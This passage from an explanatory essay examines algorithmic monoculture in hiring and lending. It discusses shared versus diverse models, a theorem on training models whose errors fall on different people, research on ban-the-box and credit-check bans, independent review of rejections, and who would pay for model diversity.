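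Lotteries do not suit every decision. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant separately. A lottery would also be wrong for a benefit that the law guarantees. When the number of jobs is fixed, a lottery can change who goes without a job but not how many people do.

### One better model or many different ones?

Firms could also reduce shared errors by using different models, but it may be in their own interest to choose similar ones. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, the latest language models led to the best hires. However, somewhat more applicants got no interviews when all firms used those models, or all used one company's models, than when firms chose models at random.

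Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm can match a variety of models if it combines them into an ensemble. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, where each estimate of a candidate's true value contained a random error with a standard deviation half that of the true values. The firms either shared one estimate of each candidate, made their own, or shared the average of the estimates they would have made separately. Sharing the average led to the best hires, separate estimates came close behind, and sharing a single estimate did worst. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the typical error by more than two thirds (to 1/√10, or about 0.32, of its original size), and every firm can use the more accurate average.

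Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build such an ensemble. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another looks at their social media. If each source adds little to the other, the designer of a shared algorithm may not pay for both. They expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm with new information can find good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of the people hired is at least half the maximum achievable, and usually much closer to the maximum.

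That guarantee concerns the firms, and an applicant can still be worse off. An ensemble makes fewer mistakes, but every firm that uses it makes the same ones. Suppose four of five models underrate a good borrower and the fifth rates her correctly. She gets one loan if each lender uses a different model, but may get none if they all use the average of the five. Hedden and Raghavan also describe an ensemble that uses the highest score from any model. She could then borrow from every lender, but so could a bad borrower whom just one model overrates.

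One advantage of a single algorithm is that an auditor can trace every outcome to one ranking. The cause of discrimination is harder to find when the result depends on many algorithms and on which firm hires first.

### Training models to fail on different people

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues ask whether one dataset can produce several models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person. Let *q* be the chance that a training run produces a model that misjudges a particular applicant. If *k* firms each train on independent data, the chance that all *k* models misjudge her is *q*ᵏ. With *q* = 0.1 and five firms, that chance is one in 100,000.

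If the firms share a dataset, retraining can correct only the mistakes caused by randomness in training. A number called the seed controls that randomness, so retraining with a new seed may give a different answer.

The main theorem covers learning methods whose mistakes come mostly from the seed. A method is ρ-pointwise replicable if, with the seed held fixed, training on two different samples gives the same answer about any one person with probability at least 1 − ρ. Suppose *q* is below one half, and a vendor trains *k* models on one dataset with a new seed for each. Then, with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset,

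chance that all *k* models misjudge her ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ.

With *q* = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the limit is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets.

The proof considers the answer each seed usually produces about her across all possible datasets. If that answer is wrong, the seed produces an error on at least half of the datasets. At most a share 2*q* of seeds can have a wrong usual answer, because otherwise the average error would exceed *q*. Replicability ensures that, on most datasets, at most a share √ρ of seeds depart from their usual answer. On those datasets, a new seed is therefore wrong with probability at most 2*q* + √ρ. Because the seeds are independent, the chance that all *k* are wrong is at most (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ.

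Surprisingly, a method chosen for its consistency produces useful variety, but it needs a lot of data. The amount grows roughly with 1/ρ², a factor of 10,000 when ρ is 0.01, while giving five models separate samples takes only five times as much data as training one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that separate samples are the better choice unless the firm needs replicability for another reason.

If a group is missing from the data, only more data can fill the gap. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, it takes about 4,600 cases to reduce the chance of missing it entirely to 1%, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that some extra data is always needed in the worst case.

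A vendor that cannot get more data could split what it has and train each firm's model on a different part. Each model would usually be a little less accurate, but fewer people would face the same mistake twice. The theory also assumes a fixed correct answer for each applicant, but whether someone repays a loan depends partly on luck.

### When hiding a record backfires

Carry-over needs a different remedy, since it can occur even if every system uses its own model. One option is to stop decision-makers from seeing certain records. "Ban the box" laws, named after a tick-box on application forms, bar employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. By 2016, 25 US states and more than 150 other jurisdictions had such policies, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*.

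In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They confirmed that the laws addressed a real barrier, since employers who asked about records called back 13.4% of applicants without a felony conviction and 8.2% of those with one. But the racial gap in callbacks grew at companies that had to remove the question.

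| | Black applicants called back | White applicants called back | White advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 7% |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 43% |

White men with records gained a lot, Black men with records gained much less, and Black men without records lost out. The likely cause is statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average for his group. Suppose an employer believes that 30% of young Black men and 10% of young White men have a conviction. When the application form asks about convictions, a Black applicant without one can say so. Once the question is removed, the employer may treat him as someone with a 30% chance of having a conviction.

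Agan and Starr think that employers also exaggerated the real difference between the groups. Having a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma predicts a criminal record much more strongly than race does, but it made no difference to callbacks.

The experiment measured callbacks rather than employment. Doleac and Hansen, in *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, compared employment as the laws took effect in different places at different times. Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among young Black men without much education and by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men. Shoag and Veuger, however, concluded that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women, according to the Washington Examiner's *Study: ‘Ban the Box’ Can Increase Racial Discrimination*.

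Bans on employers' use of credit reports had similar side effects. In *No More Credit Score*, Shoag (2016) found that the bans raised employment in the areas with the lowest credit scores. But employers began asking for more education and experience, and Black workers and people under 22 were left relatively worse off. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* found that the bans also reduced job vacancies in the affected occupations by 5.5%.

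Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that bans on credit checks in hiring lowered the rate at which Black job seekers found work by 3 percentage points and raised the rate at which Black new hires lost their jobs by 4 points. Black people have lower credit scores on average, but Bartik and Nelson argue that the effect of hiding the scores depends on how good the remaining evidence is. Interviews and other screening tools contain about 60% more noise for Black applicants than for White ones.

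In an invented example, two equally promising candidates, one Black and one White, each score 2 points above average on both an interview and a credit check. True ability has a standard deviation of 1 point, as does the credit check's error for both candidates. The interview's error has a standard deviation of 1 point for the White candidate and 1.6 points for the Black candidate. An employer that discounts each result according to its noise would estimate the candidates' ability as follows.

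| Evidence available | White candidate | Black candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and credit check | 1.33 | 1.16 |
| Interview only | 1.00 | 0.56 |

If the job requires an estimate of at least 0.75 and the employer can see the credit check, both candidates get the job. Without the credit check, only the White candidate gets it, although the employer has no prejudice and the candidates' interview scores are identical.

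Despite these results, limiting access to some records may still help. A limit is most likely to help when the record is a poor guide to the decision, as credit history was for tenants whose vouchers paid most of their rent, or when applicants can offer better evidence in its place.

Adding information can also help. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files contain so little information. A fuller file might help these borrowers more than a ban.

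### What makes a second look independent?

A review can catch both shared errors and carried-over ones if it doesn't repeat the first decision. Suppose a screen wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and a human reviewer working alone would wrongly reject 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of good applicants are rejected both times. If the reviewer simply follows the screen in four out of five cases, 8.4% are rejected both times, so the review corrects few of the screen's mistakes.

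An independent reviewer needs to reach a judgement before seeing the score. On Ganesh and colleagues' hiring panels, evaluators kept another panel member's bias after reading that member's comments, even when the panel mixed different models, and people may do the same. The reviewer also needs evidence that the first system lacked and the power to override its result. Mary Louis's rent references were evidence of this kind, but the staff said they could not override her SafeRent result. If an appeal reveals an error in a record, the correction has to reach every organisation that received the record. Asking a second language model is a weaker safeguard, because different models often give the same wrong answer.

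The average position in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications, and the screen would typically reject about 1,000 of them. At five minutes each, a recruiter would need about 84 hours to reconsider those rejections, and Bommasani and colleagues regard a manual review of every application as infeasible. Manual review is more realistic with fewer applicants. They cite research in which employers shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

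Combining appeals with a review of a random sample of rejections, which Creel and Hellman also suggest, would take less time. Fifty reviews would take about four hours. They would reach some people who don't know they can appeal, and the employer would learn how often its screen was wrong, as it would with the exploring résumé screen.

Relying on human inconsistency to spread rejections around is not enough. Judges often disagree about the same case, but Jain and colleagues point out that social prejudices still concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

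A second look doesn't always require a reviewer. Pymetrics made people wait 330 days after their first attempt before they could replay its games. A shorter wait would have helped applicants who had just had a bad day.

### Who would pay for variety?

A lender can in principle profit by serving good borrowers whom its competitors wrongly refuse, but the profit may be small. Suppose 100,000 good borrowers and 20,000 bad ones apply to lenders that share a model, which misjudges 10% of each group, so they refuse 10,000 good borrowers and 18,000 bad ones. A new lender then builds an independent model with the same error rates and offers loans to the people the others refused.

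The lender approves 9,000 good borrowers and 1,800 bad ones, so 17% of its customers default, compared with 2% at the other lenders. If it earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, it makes $1,800, which may not cover the cost of the model. The 9,000 good borrowers who finally get a loan may gain far more than that, but the lender cannot collect that gain from them. An employer that tries out unusual candidates has a similar problem, because its competitors can learn from the results without sharing the cost.

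Firms that share an algorithm have one selfish reason to behave differently, since otherwise they may all pursue the same people. Suppose two firms can each make one offer, and both value the top candidate at 10 and the second at 8. If both make an offer to the top candidate, each has an even chance of getting her, worth 5 on average. A firm that expects this would do better to approach the second candidate, but its rival may reason the same way. If neither knows what the other will do, the stable strategy is for each to choose the top candidate two thirds of the time. They then approach the same person 56% of the time, which leaves one job empty.

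Hedden and Raghavan cite work by Baek and others (2025) on how firms might hire strategically to reduce this congestion. In the two-firm example, strategic hiring helps the second-best candidate, and the firms would do better still if they could agree on which firm approaches which candidate. But neither firm has any reason to consider a candidate the shared algorithm wrongly ranks near the bottom.

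Helping that person may require lenders to share a target for the final outcome. For example, a regulator could require that no more than 2% of good borrowers in a market be refused by every lender. Each lender would prefer that another take the extra risk, so the regulator would also have to divide the cost, perhaps through a levy that funds loans to people every lender has refused.

A vendor could meet a similar target among its own customers more easily, because it can see all their results. It could train each customer's model on separate data and run a separate lottery for each. A customer might object to paying for a screen that is slightly less accurate than the vendor could supply, but it would have less reason to object if rival vendors had to meet the same target.

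This kind of target is hard to fund and hard to measure. Nobody can tell how many of the people rejected by every lender's model would repay a loan unless someone lends to at least a few of them.
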